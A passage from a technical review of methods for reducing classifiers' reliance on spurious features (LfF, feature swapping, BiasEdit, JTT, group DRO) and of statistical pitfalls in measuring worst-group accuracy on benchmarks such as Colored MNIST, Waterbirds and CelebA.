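1. Update the biased network with a loss that favours examples it already gets right. If *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label, the loss is (1 − *p^q*)/*q*, with *q* = 0.7. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by *p^q*, which is 0.93 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.20 at *p* = 0.1. The biased network therefore concentrates on the easy, mostly aligned examples.
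2. Compute a relative difficulty weight for each example from the ordinary losses of the two networks, smoothed over time:

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{biased}}(x)+\ell_{\text{main}}(x)}$$

3. Update the main network with the ordinary loss multiplied by *W*.

An aligned image with a loss of 0.01 in the biased network and 0.5 in the main one gets a weight of 0.02, while a conflicting image with losses of 4 and 1 gets a weight of 0.8. LfF's gain over ERM depends on the special loss used to train the biased network. With an ordinary loss for that network, LfF scored 49.9% at 1% conflicting examples, no better than ERM, compared with 74.0% for the full method.

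Nam and colleagues tabulated unbiased accuracy (*U*) and conflicting accuracy (*C*). Aligned accuracy is 10*U* − 9*C*, from the formula above. The table lists all three for Colored MNIST, in per cent.

| Conflicting share in training | ERM: aligned / conflicting / unbiased | LfF: aligned / conflicting / unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8 / 75.2 / 77.6 | 82.0 / 85.8 / 85.4 |
| 2% | 99.7 / 58.1 / 62.3 | 78.8 / 80.7 / 80.5 |
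| 1% | 99.9 / 44.8 / 50.3 | 72.4 / 74.2 / 74.0 |
| 0.5% | 100 / 28.2 / 35.3 | 62.5 / 63.5 / 63.4 |

LfF's aligned and conflicting accuracies are nearly equal, which is good evidence that a matching colour no longer helps the network on average. But the network is also much worse at recognising digits than one trained on uncorrelated data. At the 0.5% share, its aligned accuracy is 37 points lower than with ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the same share, the same calculation gives LfF about 59% on aligned examples and 29% on conflicting ones, so the network still relies considerably on the spurious correlation.

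### More varied conflicting examples

Lee and colleagues suspected that the main network was memorising its few conflicting examples. To test this on Colored MNIST, they varied how many different conflicting images were available and how often the network saw them, and found that variety mattered more than repetition. Unbiased accuracy was 67.2% when conflicting images came from the 1% dataset and filled half of every batch. It was 78.0% when they came from the more varied 5% dataset but filled only 1% of every batch.

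Their method therefore creates new combinations of label and attribute features inside the network. It uses LfF's weights to train one encoder to learn features of the label and another to learn features of the attribute. After 10,000 training steps, it starts swapping attribute features between images, so the shape of one digit appears with the colour of another. The table gives Lee and colleagues' results in per cent, as unbiased accuracy for the first two datasets and conflicting accuracy for BFFHQ.

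| Dataset | Conflicting share | ERM | LfF | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2 | 52.5 | 65.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2 | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9 | 62.2 | 63.9 |

LfF scores 11 points lower here at 0.5% on Colored MNIST than in its original paper, and falls slightly below ERM at 5%.

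*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains on data in which every example is bias-aligned. Such data can't show whether the label means the digit or the colour, so a correction needs outside knowledge. The method uses a vision-language model to list what each image contains, then picks out the attribute most informative about each label. An image editor changes either that attribute or the label's own features, for instance turning a young woman into a young man, and an ordinary network trains on the original and edited images together.

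On Colored MNIST, this raised accuracy on bias-conflicting examples from 0.6% to 91.3%, while LfF and feature swapping stayed near 1%. On BFFHQ, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting examples from 38.0% to 62.5%, while accuracy on bias-aligned examples was 98.9%. The 36-point gap suggests that the network still relies heavily on gender or something correlated with it.

### Over-correction

A model can also score well on conflicting examples by using the attribute in reverse. In BFFHQ, a model that calls every man young and every woman old has a conflicting accuracy of 100% and an aligned accuracy of 0%. It depends on gender as completely as a model that does the opposite, but a paper that reports only conflicting accuracy would not show this.

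Seo and colleagues published results that come close to this. Following earlier papers, they stopped training each method when its conflicting accuracy on the test set was highest, and they also measured aligned accuracy. Dogs & Cats is a two-label dataset whose attribute is how light or dark the fur is. SelecMix trains on blends of images, and "LfF + BE" is a version of LfF with a more strongly biased first network. The table gives conflicting accuracy, aligned accuracy and their mean, in per cent.

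| Method | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.8 / 93.5 / 59.7 | 34.2 / 93.7 / 63.9 |
| LfF + BE | 74.9 / 39.0 / 57.0 | 75.0 / 38.2 / 56.6 |
| SelecMix | 81.0 / 29.0 / 55.0 | 83.7 / 27.9 / 55.8 |
| BiasEdit | 69.0 / 94.4 / 81.7 | 69.0 / 83.1 / 76.1 |

SelecMix has the highest accuracy on conflicting examples on both datasets and the lowest mean of these four methods. Its accuracy on aligned examples is below chance. If the toy classifier from earlier fits Dogs & Cats and has no offset, ERM's accuracies correspond to a reliance *r* of about 1.1 and SelecMix's to about −0.7. SelecMix reversed the reliance and reduced its size by only about a third. The core signal *m* also fell, from 0.43 to 0.16.

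LfF's weights could lead a network to learn the reversed rule. Suppose 5% of the training examples conflict, and the weights are 0.8 for conflicting examples and 0.02 for aligned ones, as in the earlier calculation. Conflicting examples then carry 68% of the total weight. In a task with two labels, a network that always predicted the opposite of what the attribute suggests would be right on 68% of the weighted data. The formula does not correct this, because if the main network gets worse on aligned images, its loss on them rises and their weight falls further.

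Reversing the bias raises conflicting accuracy much less when there are many labels. A model that ignores digit shapes and only rules out the digit paired with the colour guesses among the other nine. Its conflicting accuracy rises from 10% to 11.1%, its aligned accuracy falls to zero, and its unbiased accuracy stays at 10%. Conflicting accuracy is therefore most misleading on two-label datasets such as BFFHQ, where papers have often reported it alone.

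Reporting aligned accuracy as well makes reversal visible, because a reversed model scores lower on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. WGA also penalises reversal, since it includes the aligned groups. SelecMix's WGA on Dogs & Cats can't be above 29.0%. But a low WGA alone would not show whether the model followed the attribute or went against it.

### Several attributes at once

Colored MNIST has only one spurious attribute, and its designers know what it is. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST to remove both simplifications. Each image is a three-by-three grid with the digit in one cell. Seven properties correlate with the digit: its colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. Each property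 takes the digit's usual value in 70% of training images and 10% of test images.

If the seven properties vary independently, only 8% of training images are aligned on all of them. Crossing ten digits with seven ten-valued properties gives 100 million groups, so nobody could measure WGA over all of them. For each property, Shrestha and colleagues instead compared accuracy on images with the digit's usual value to accuracy on the rest.

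Five corrections received the labels for one property but not for the other six. Averaged over the choice of property, all five had lower unbiased accuracy than ERM's 42.0%. Group DRO reached 27.2%. The table shows results for group upweighting, a form of reweighting by group, when it received the labels for the digit's colour. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on images with the usual value and on the rest.

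| Property | ERM | Upweighting by digit colour |
|---|---|---|
| Digit colour (labelled) | 74.6 / 38.7 | 22.8 / 19.0 |
| Background colour (hidden) | 70.3 / 39.1 | 48.6 / 16.1 |
| Distractor shape (hidden) | 69.2 / 39.2 | 52.0 / 15.7 |
| Texture (hidden) | 69.4 / 39.1 | 50.5 / 15.7 |

The gap for digit colour almost disappeared, and the gaps for the hidden properties grew slightly. Unbiased accuracy fell from 42.0 to 19.4%. A study that measured only digit colour could have reported, perhaps correctly, that the correction nearly eliminated reliance on colour, and missed that the network now depended mostly on other spurious properties.

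LfF did best on Biased MNIST, at 56.6%, perhaps because it does not need anyone to name the attribute. But it can still miss attributes. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) coloured the left and right halves of the background separately and found that LfF's biased network picked up only the left colour, which had the stronger correlation.

Whether a property becomes a shortcut also depends on the network. The digit's position made little difference to accuracy in Shrestha and colleagues' main experiments, with gaps of 2 to 9 points. Adding layers that give a network access to coordinates widened the gaps to between 11 and 26 points, although the correlation in the data had not changed.

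### The data used for tuning

Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the data that researchers use to choose settings. They scored validation results with a weighted mean of the group accuracies, where *p_g* is a group's share of the training data:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

Group accuracies can be combined into one score by weighting each group by its size raised to the power *α*. The score equals the adjusted average at *α* = 1 and average-group accuracy at *α* = 0. At *α* = −1 the smallest groups count most, and accuracy on blond men makes up 91% of the score on CelebA. Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method and used the score to choose among them, with values of *α* from −1 to 2. Accuracy on blond men varied most for group DRO, group upweighting and one other method that uses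 attribute labels.

An attempt to reproduce LfF's published CelebA results failed. With the default *q* of 0.7, LfF classified 86% of blond men correctly but did poorly on the other groups. The best setting, *q* = 0.1, gave an average-group accuracy of 77.8%, below ERM's 80.3%.

The SelecMix results on Waterbirds also depended heavily on this choice. When Seo and colleagues chose the stopping point using held-out data that resembled the training set, SelecMix scored 54.7% on conflicting examples and 84.2% on aligned ones, instead of 83.7% and 27.9%. Depending on when training stops, the same method can appear to leave some reliance on the spurious feature or to reverse it.

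### Weak correlations and natural data

Synthetic images allow strong tests of whether a network relies on a spurious feature. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that a researcher can recolour any digit in Colored MNIST and know exactly what changed. The researcher can also train the same network on an uncorrelated copy of the data to see how accurate it could have been without the correlation. In BFFHQ, both would require an image editor that changes a person's gender and nothing else.

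The strength of the correlation in synthetic benchmarks is less realistic. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how far each attribute value shifts the distribution of labels, and what share of examples have a value that shifts it substantially. That share was 100% in the standard synthetic benchmarks, but only 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 15% for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments. So most examples in COCO and COMPAS were neither bias-aligned nor bias-conflicting.

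Kuang and colleagues then built versions of Colored MNIST with weaker or less widespread correlations. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

| Correlation in the training data | ERM | LfF | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for every colour | 53.4 | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| Strong, for few colours | 89.8 | 63.3 | 72.2 |
| Weak | 91.7 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 75.2 |

Both corrections help only in the first row. LfF gains 11 points there and loses 22 to 27 in the others. Kuang and colleagues attribute this drop to the biased network, which learns the digits themselves when most images have no misleading colour. Its training loss on those images is then low, so the main network gives them little weight and learns mostly from the rest. Shuffling patches of each image before it enters the biased network destroys the digit's shape but keeps its colour. This raised LfF's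 accuracy on uncorrelated data from 70.2% to 93.2%.

The loss of accuracy varies between experiments. Kuang and colleagues found that LfF lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 52.0% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 without a correlation. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023) reports a much smaller drop, from 73.0% to 71.3%, on a version with nearly balanced aligned and conflicting examples. In both cases, someone who did not know whether their data contained a strong correlation would have got higher accuracy from ordinary training than from LfF.

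## How much of a worst-group score is sampling noise

A test set is a sample, so a model's accuracy on it differs by chance from its accuracy on new images of the same kind. Pooled scores on Colored MNIST average over thousands of digits, but worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA usually depends on 180 photographs of blond men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the test groups for both standard image benchmarks:

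| Waterbirds | Test images | CelebA | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,255 | Dark-haired woman | 9,767 |
| Landbird on water | 2,255 | Dark-haired man | 7,535 |
| Waterbird on land | 642 | Blond woman | 2,480 |
| Waterbird on water | 642 | Blond man | 180 |

The two groups of 642 are the waterbirds, one of them bias-aligned. Landbirds on water are rare in training but have 2,255 test images.

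### Error bars for one group

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of *p* on a group, and the test set holds *n* independent examples of it. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points for 642 images and 2.2 points for 180. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 95% intervals of about ±2.3 and ±4.4 points, compared with ±1.2 for 2,255 images. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared this formula with the variation they got by resampling the data of three classification tasks, and found a reasonable match. They note that correlated errors make the true spread wider. CelebA contains several photographs of most of its celebrities, so ±4.4 is probably somewhat too narrow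 for blond men.

The formula needs *p*, and in practice researchers put in the measured accuracy *p̂*. This works badly near 100% or in very small groups. A model that gets all 180 blond men right would have a standard error of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that tests based on this variance can then find differences that are not there, and proposes a Bayesian test for small groups instead. For a single accuracy, a simpler remedy is the Wilson interval, which contains every *p* that the measured accuracy does not reject. With *z* = 1.96 it is

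$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 180 correct out of 180, the Wilson interval runs from 97.9 to 100%. For 18 correct out of 20, the ordinary interval runs from 77 to 103% and the Wilson interval from 70 to 97%. At 162 out of 180, the two differ by less than a point at either end, so the choice matters little for most published scores. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across groups of patients, uses the Wilson interval for accuracy and other proportions.

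### Why the lowest of several accuracies is too low

WGA is the minimum of several noisy numbers, and the minimum tends to pick out a group that was unlucky. If *k* groups have the same true accuracy *p* and the same standard error *σ*, then approximately

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{WGA}]\approx p-c_k\,\sigma$$

where *c_k* is how far the lowest of *k* standard normal draws falls below zero on average. Octadion and colleagues give *c*₂ = 0.564 and *c*₄ = 1.029. Two groups of 642 with a true accuracy of 90% therefore have an expected minimum about 0.7 points lower, and four groups of 180 have one about 2.3 points lower. With the real group sizes and all four groups at 90%, the expected WGA is about 89.0% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

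The bias nearly disappears when one group is far behind. An ERM model that gets 45% of blond men right does much better on every other group, so the minimum is the accuracy on blond men, which is unbiased. A correction that evens out the groups introduces the bias, so its measured gain is about a point too small. The bias can also affect the ranking of corrections. Suppose one correction leaves blond men at 90% and every other group at 97%, and another brings all four groups to 90%. Both have a true WGA of 90%, but on CelebA the second would score about a point lower on average.

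Octadion and colleagues observed this change in their experiments on prediction sets, which measured coverage, the rate at which a set contains the right label. When all groups shared one threshold, the same group was worst in 85 to 100% of evaluations of the ERM models. When each group had its own threshold, no group was worst in more than 41%. Average coverage over the groups was then close to the 90% target, but the worst group's coverage was 86.6% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. In a simulation where every group's true coverage was 90%, the worst group's measured coverage was 87.0% and 88.5%, so most of the shortfall came from taking the lowest of several noisy estimates.

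A researcher could avoid the bias by finding the worst group on validation data and reporting that group's test accuracy. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen group, but if the choice is wrong, it overstates the true minimum. Publishing the accuracy and size of every group lets readers do either calculation.

### What the spread over seeds leaves out

Most papers train each method three times with different random seeds and report the mean WGA with its standard deviation. Every run is scored on the same test images, so if the 180 blond men happen to be unusually easy to classify, they are easy for all three runs, and the standard deviation does not reflect it.

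Let *p_i* be the share of training runs that classify image *i* correctly. If a run's errors on different images are independent, the binomial variance splits into two parts:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}}_{\text{varies between seeds}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}}_{\text{depends on which images are in the test set}}$$

Averaging over more seeds reduces only the noise from differences between training runs. If every run gets the same images right, that noise is zero and the published error bar is ±0, but the uncertainty about accuracy on new images is as large as before.

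Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, come close to this case. Their method generates extra training images that resemble rare clusters in the data. On CelebA they report a WGA of 44.6 ± 0.3% for ERM and 85.7 ± 0.3% for their method, each over three runs. Each of the 180 blond men counts for 0.56 points. The reported figures match exactly if the ERM runs got 80, 80 and 81 of them right and the other runs got 154, 154 and 155, in which case each method's runs would have differed by only one photograph. The binomial standard error at 85.7% is 2.6 points, so a 95% interval for new photographs would be about ±5 points.

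Seeds can also vary by more than the binomial formula allows. On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues' ERM baseline has a WGA of 73.2 ± 4.2%. If the runs were equally good and made independent errors on 642 images, the standard deviation should be at most about 1.7 points, so the runs probably differed in true accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports deviations of 1.5, 7.1 and 2.5 points for three methods on the same benchmark. (Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it.)

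Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, studied when differences in test accuracy between seeds reflect differences in true accuracy. Jordan trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. With the longest training, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.03 points. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test set averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the other half.

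For tasks with two labels, Jordan predicts that the variance in accuracy between seeds is the error rate divided by 2*n*. At 90% accuracy, this gives a standard deviation of 1.7 points on 180 images and 0.9 on 642. The derivation assumes that if 70% of runs label an image a waterbird, about 70% of such images are waterbirds. This is unlikely to hold within a bias-conflicting group, where runs that follow the background give the same wrong answer. Jordan also found that true accuracy varied much more between seeds when the test data differed from the training data. For networks trained on the ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Bias-conflicting groups also differ from the training data, which may explain the large deviations for ERM on Waterbirds.

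A third source of variation is how researchers divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The standard benchmarks fix this division, so the error bar also leaves out the variation it causes. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources separately on five tasks and found that resampling the data caused the most variation. Random starting weights generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the hyperparameter search. They recommend varying as many of these sources as possible between runs, including the test set.

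Octadion and colleagues report how much worst-group coverage varies with the training seed and with the random split of held-out images into a part for setting thresholds and a part for testing. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 0.3 points across seeds and 2.6 points across splits. Across their eight combinations of network and dataset, the standard deviation was 5 to 17 times as large across splits as across seeds. The ratio may be smaller in other experiments, because most of the network was frozen here and changing the seed could have little effect.

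### Comparing two methods on the same images

Suppose method A gets 162 of the 180 blond men right (90%) and method B gets 153 (85%). If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{180}+\frac{0.85\times0.15}{180}}=3.5\text{ points}$$

The gap of 5 points is 1.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.15, well short of the usual 0.05.

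But both methods classified the same photographs, and some photographs are hard for any model. Sutariya and Petersen point out that this makes comparing models a paired problem, unlike comparing one model's accuracy on different groups. McNemar's test uses the pairing by looking only at the images on which one method is right and the other wrong:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 150 | 12 |
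| **A wrong** | 3 | 15 |

If the methods were equally accurate, each of the 15 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then be 0.035, so the same 5-point gap now counts as significant. It would not be significant if the methods disagreed more often, with 19 images favouring A and 10 favouring B. The accuracies would still be 90% and 85%, but the p-value would be about 0.14.

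How large a gap must be therefore depends on how often the methods disagree. If exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the images, the gap needs to be roughly 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*):

| Share of images on which exactly one method is right | Gap needed on 180 images | Gap needed on 642 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 4.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 18% | 6.2 points | 3.3 points |

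The last row is what two methods with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would be expected to produce, and it matches the unpaired calculation. The middle row is probably more realistic for similar methods because, as Jordan notes, two runs of the same training usually disagree about as often as each is wrong. The exact test is slightly stricter than this approximation. Even when every disagreement favours the same method, it takes at least six to reach significance at the 0.05 level. A gap between two trained models therefore cannot be significant if it is smaller than six images, which is 3.3 points on 180 images or 0.9 on 642.

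When methods A and B are each trained with several seeds, a researcher can compute, for each test image, the share of A's runs that classify it correctly minus the share of B's runs that do. The mean of these differences is the accuracy gap between the methods, and their standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of test images, is the gap's standard error. This standard error accounts for the choice of test images and for independent errors between runs, but not for a seed that makes a whole run better or worse.

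### Published gaps

Papers rarely publish predictions for each image and often copy baseline scores from earlier papers, so readers can usually do only the unpaired calculation. The table applies it to several gaps, assuming the worst group has 642 images on Waterbirds and 180 on CelebA. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, DISC looks for concepts whose link to the label is unstable, and MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained model uses most. Park and colleagues compare PDE, which adds training data in stages, with their own penalty on reliance.

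| Comparison | Dataset | WGA | Gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: their method and DISC | Waterbirds | 89.5 / 88.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Luo and colleagues: their method and MaskTune | CelebA | 85.7 / 78.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Park and colleagues: their method and PDE | Waterbirds | 91.2 / 90.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Park and colleagues: their method and PDE | CelebA | 91.4 / 91.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
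| Seo and Han: group DRO and ERM, both scaled | Waterbirds | 89.1 / 81.6 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Seo and Han: group DRO and ERM, both scaled | CelebA | 89.7 / 82.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues: chosen and group-matched random images | Waterbirds | 68.6 / 63.7 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

These thresholds are for single runs. If Jordan's formula holds, averaging over three seeds lowers them by about a fifth at 90% accuracy, but if the runs make the same errors, it hardly lowers them at all. The three gaps that fall just short of the thresholds could therefore be real, and a paired test might well confirm them. For example, the lead over MaskTune is 14 photographs, which would be significant if the two methods disagreed on at most about 44.

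The other shortfalls are much larger. The lead over DISC on Waterbirds is about five images, too few for any paired test on single runs to confirm. On CelebA, the lead over PDE is less than one image of a blond man. The score of 91.4 ± 0.1% in that row also suggests that blond men were not the worst group in every run, because over a handful of runs a difference of even one such image would produce a larger deviation. If so, the worst group changed from run to run, as one would expect once a correction has evened out accuracy across groups.

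In several experiments on CelebA, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 25 points or more over unscaled ERM, far more than sampling noise would explain. Sampling noise therefore gives little reason to doubt that corrections raise worst-group accuracy, but it makes most rankings among the best corrections unreliable. It also affects model selection, because the Waterbirds validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land and the CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men.

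### Correcting measures of disparity

Noise exaggerates the differences between groups for the same reason that it lowers the minimum. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this for six common summaries of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst group. For the variance between groups, they give the exact size of the error. If *K* groups have true accuracies *μ_k*, measured accuracies *Y_k* and standard errors *σ_k*, then

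$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)]=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2$$

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the group accuracies corrects for sampling noise. Suppose a corrected model scores 92% and 91% on the two landbird groups of Waterbirds, 89% on waterbirds on land, and 92% on waterbirds on water. The standard deviation of these four accuracies is 1.4 points before subtracting the noise and 1.1 points after. This subtraction assumes that the groups' errors are independent and that their standard errors are estimated without bias, which is hardest for the smallest groups.

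A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the measure each time. Lum and colleagues found that this adds sampling noise a second time. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with one layer of noise subtracted. With both layers subtracted, over 99% of the intervals contained the true variance, and between 93 and 95% did when the groups truly differed. On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in a classifier's true positive rate between races and between age groups, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

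This method estimates how much the groups differ overall, but it does not correct WGA or identify the worst group. With only four groups, the variance is also a rough measure.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Other methods improve the estimate for a small group by using data from the rest. Empirical Bayes assumes that the groups' true accuracies come from a common distribution with mean *μ* and variance *τ*², and moves each measured accuracy towards the mean:

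$$\hat\mu_k=Y_k+\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2}\,(\mu-Y_k)$$

If blond men score 80%, the mean is 92% and *τ* is 5 points, the estimate for blond men becomes 83.1%. The James–Stein estimator is similar but, in its usual form, does not assume a common distribution. It lowers the total error over all groups, though it can worsen the estimate for an unusual group.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) predict each group's accuracy from its attributes, such as age and race, and from other properties of its members. The regression also has a separate term for each group, so it can reproduce the raw accuracies if the data support them. Cross-validation sets the strength of a penalty that shrinks all the terms. The method therefore assumes that groups with shared attributes tend to have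 similar accuracies, but its estimates can depart from this pattern as the groups grow.

They tested it on hospital records, drawing samples of 5,000 patients from a much larger set that they treated as the truth. Nearly half of the 32 groups in a sample had fewer than 25 patients. Empirical Bayes, James–Stein and the regression were much more accurate than the raw estimates, especially for small groups. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should.

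The intervals from *Model-based metrics* (2021) were narrower still but contained the true value too rarely. The method models the distribution of the classifier's scores and shares information between related groups, so it depends on that model being correct. Its estimates for different groups are also correlated, which complicates comparisons between them.

*SureMap* (2024) treats the group accuracies as the means of a joint normal distribution and can also use results from related tasks. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) uses descriptions of the groups, such as the topic of a set of questions. Both are designed to minimize the average error across groups, which doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the lowest accuracy.

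These methods suit audits with dozens of groups better than benchmarks with four. Empirical Bayes treats the accuracy for blond men as a random draw from the same distribution as the other groups' accuracies, although researchers single out blond men because they expect lower accuracy. A penalised regression on label and background has a related problem, because it shrinks the interaction terms that capture the gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups. The model could then look less reliant on the spurious feature than it is, unless the researcher adds an unpenalised term for whether a group is bias-aligned.

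*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the average loss on the worst subpopulation of at least a given size, rather than on fixed groups. The user chooses the minimum size, such as 5% of the population, and the features that define the subpopulations. The method predicts the loss from these features on one part of the data and uses another part to correct the estimate. Its confidence intervals are valid for large samples, but it will not find a subpopulation that the chosen features do not distinguish.

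## What group labels are needed for and what happens when they are missing or wrong

To compute worst-group accuracy (WGA), a researcher must know the group of every test example. In Waterbirds, the groups are already known because its makers chose the background behind each bird. For most datasets, someone must think of the spurious attribute and then record it for each example. In CivilComments, annotators marked every demographic identity that a comment mentions.

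### Three uses of the same labels

Researchers use group labels to train a model, to choose its settings and to compute its final score. The settings include the learning rate, the strength of regularisation, when to stop training and any constants in the correction method.

Group DRO uses labels for all three purposes, and newer methods try to use fewer. SSA, from *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022), predicts the missing training labels from a few known ones. uLA, from *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023), forms substitute groups from the predictions of a deliberately simple classifier. The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues also form substitute groups, based on whether an earlier stage of the model classified each example correctly. The table shows where each method needs group labels.

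| Method | Training | Choosing settings | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, balancing by group | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
| SSA, last-layer retraining in its usual form | Validation set | Validation set | Test set |
| Learning from Failure (LfF), Just Train Twice (JTT) | None | Validation set | Test set |
| MaskTune, uLA, neural classification trees | None | None | Test set |

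LfF and JTT, which papers often describe as working without group labels, do without them only in training. The last column is the same for every method because showing that worst-group accuracy rose requires a test set with group labels.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of steps, *T*.
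2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set that contains each of these examples *λ* times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way.

The method relies on the first network learning the background before it memorises the exceptions, so that most of its errors are bias-conflicting. Garg and colleagues derive how large this majority is. Let *ρ* be the share of training examples that are bias-aligned, and let *ε* be the share on which the network's answer differs from the one that the background suggests. If *ε* is the same in every group, then

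$$P(\text{conflicting}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds, *ρ* is 0.95. With *ε* = 0.02, 72% of the errors are bias-conflicting, but with *ε* = 0.2 only 17% are.

The makeup of the second training set is just as sensitive to *ε*. With *ε* = 0.02, the first network misclassifies about 235 of the 240 bias-conflicting training images and 91 bias-aligned ones. With *λ* = 50, bias-conflicting images make up 57% of the second training set, so the background predicts the wrong bird slightly more often than the right one. With *ε* = 0.2 and the same *λ*, they make up 16%. If the first network trains until it makes no errors, JTT is the same as ERM.

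Without group labels, one can't tell which of these cases applies. Liu and colleagues therefore chose *T*, *λ*, the learning rate and the regularisation using the second network's WGA on a validation set with group labels, and they found these labels essential. With this tuning, JTT improved WGA over ERM by an average of 16.2 points across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

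Some of the gain may come from the tuning. Tsirigotis and colleagues list a WGA of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA for ERM without validation labels. From a different paper, they list 86.7% and 77.8% for ERM with them, which is close to JTT's 86% and 81%. (Nam and colleagues describe the lower pair as tuned with validation labels too, so part of the difference may have another cause.)

### Choosing settings on a few images

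Suppose a researcher tries 24 settings that all have a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land, and keeps the one with the highest validation score. The winning score will usually be above 90% by chance. The table gives the expected winning score in per cent, calculated from the binomial distribution, assuming that the settings make independent errors and that only this group's score affects the choice.

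| Settings tried | 133 images in the group | 13 images in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 98.2 |
| 24 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| 96 | 95.9 | 100.0 |

The column with 133 images matches the standard Waterbirds validation set. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose validation set keeps the training set's correlation, as a user's own data probably would. Only 13 of the 1,199 images in that validation set show waterbirds on land.

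Some methods are tuned on even fewer examples. For last-layer retraining, Holstege and colleagues fitted the final layer on half of the validation set and chose among 24 penalty strengths by worst-group accuracy on the other half. Each half has six or seven waterbirds on land. They chose among 96 combinations of settings for another method in the same way.

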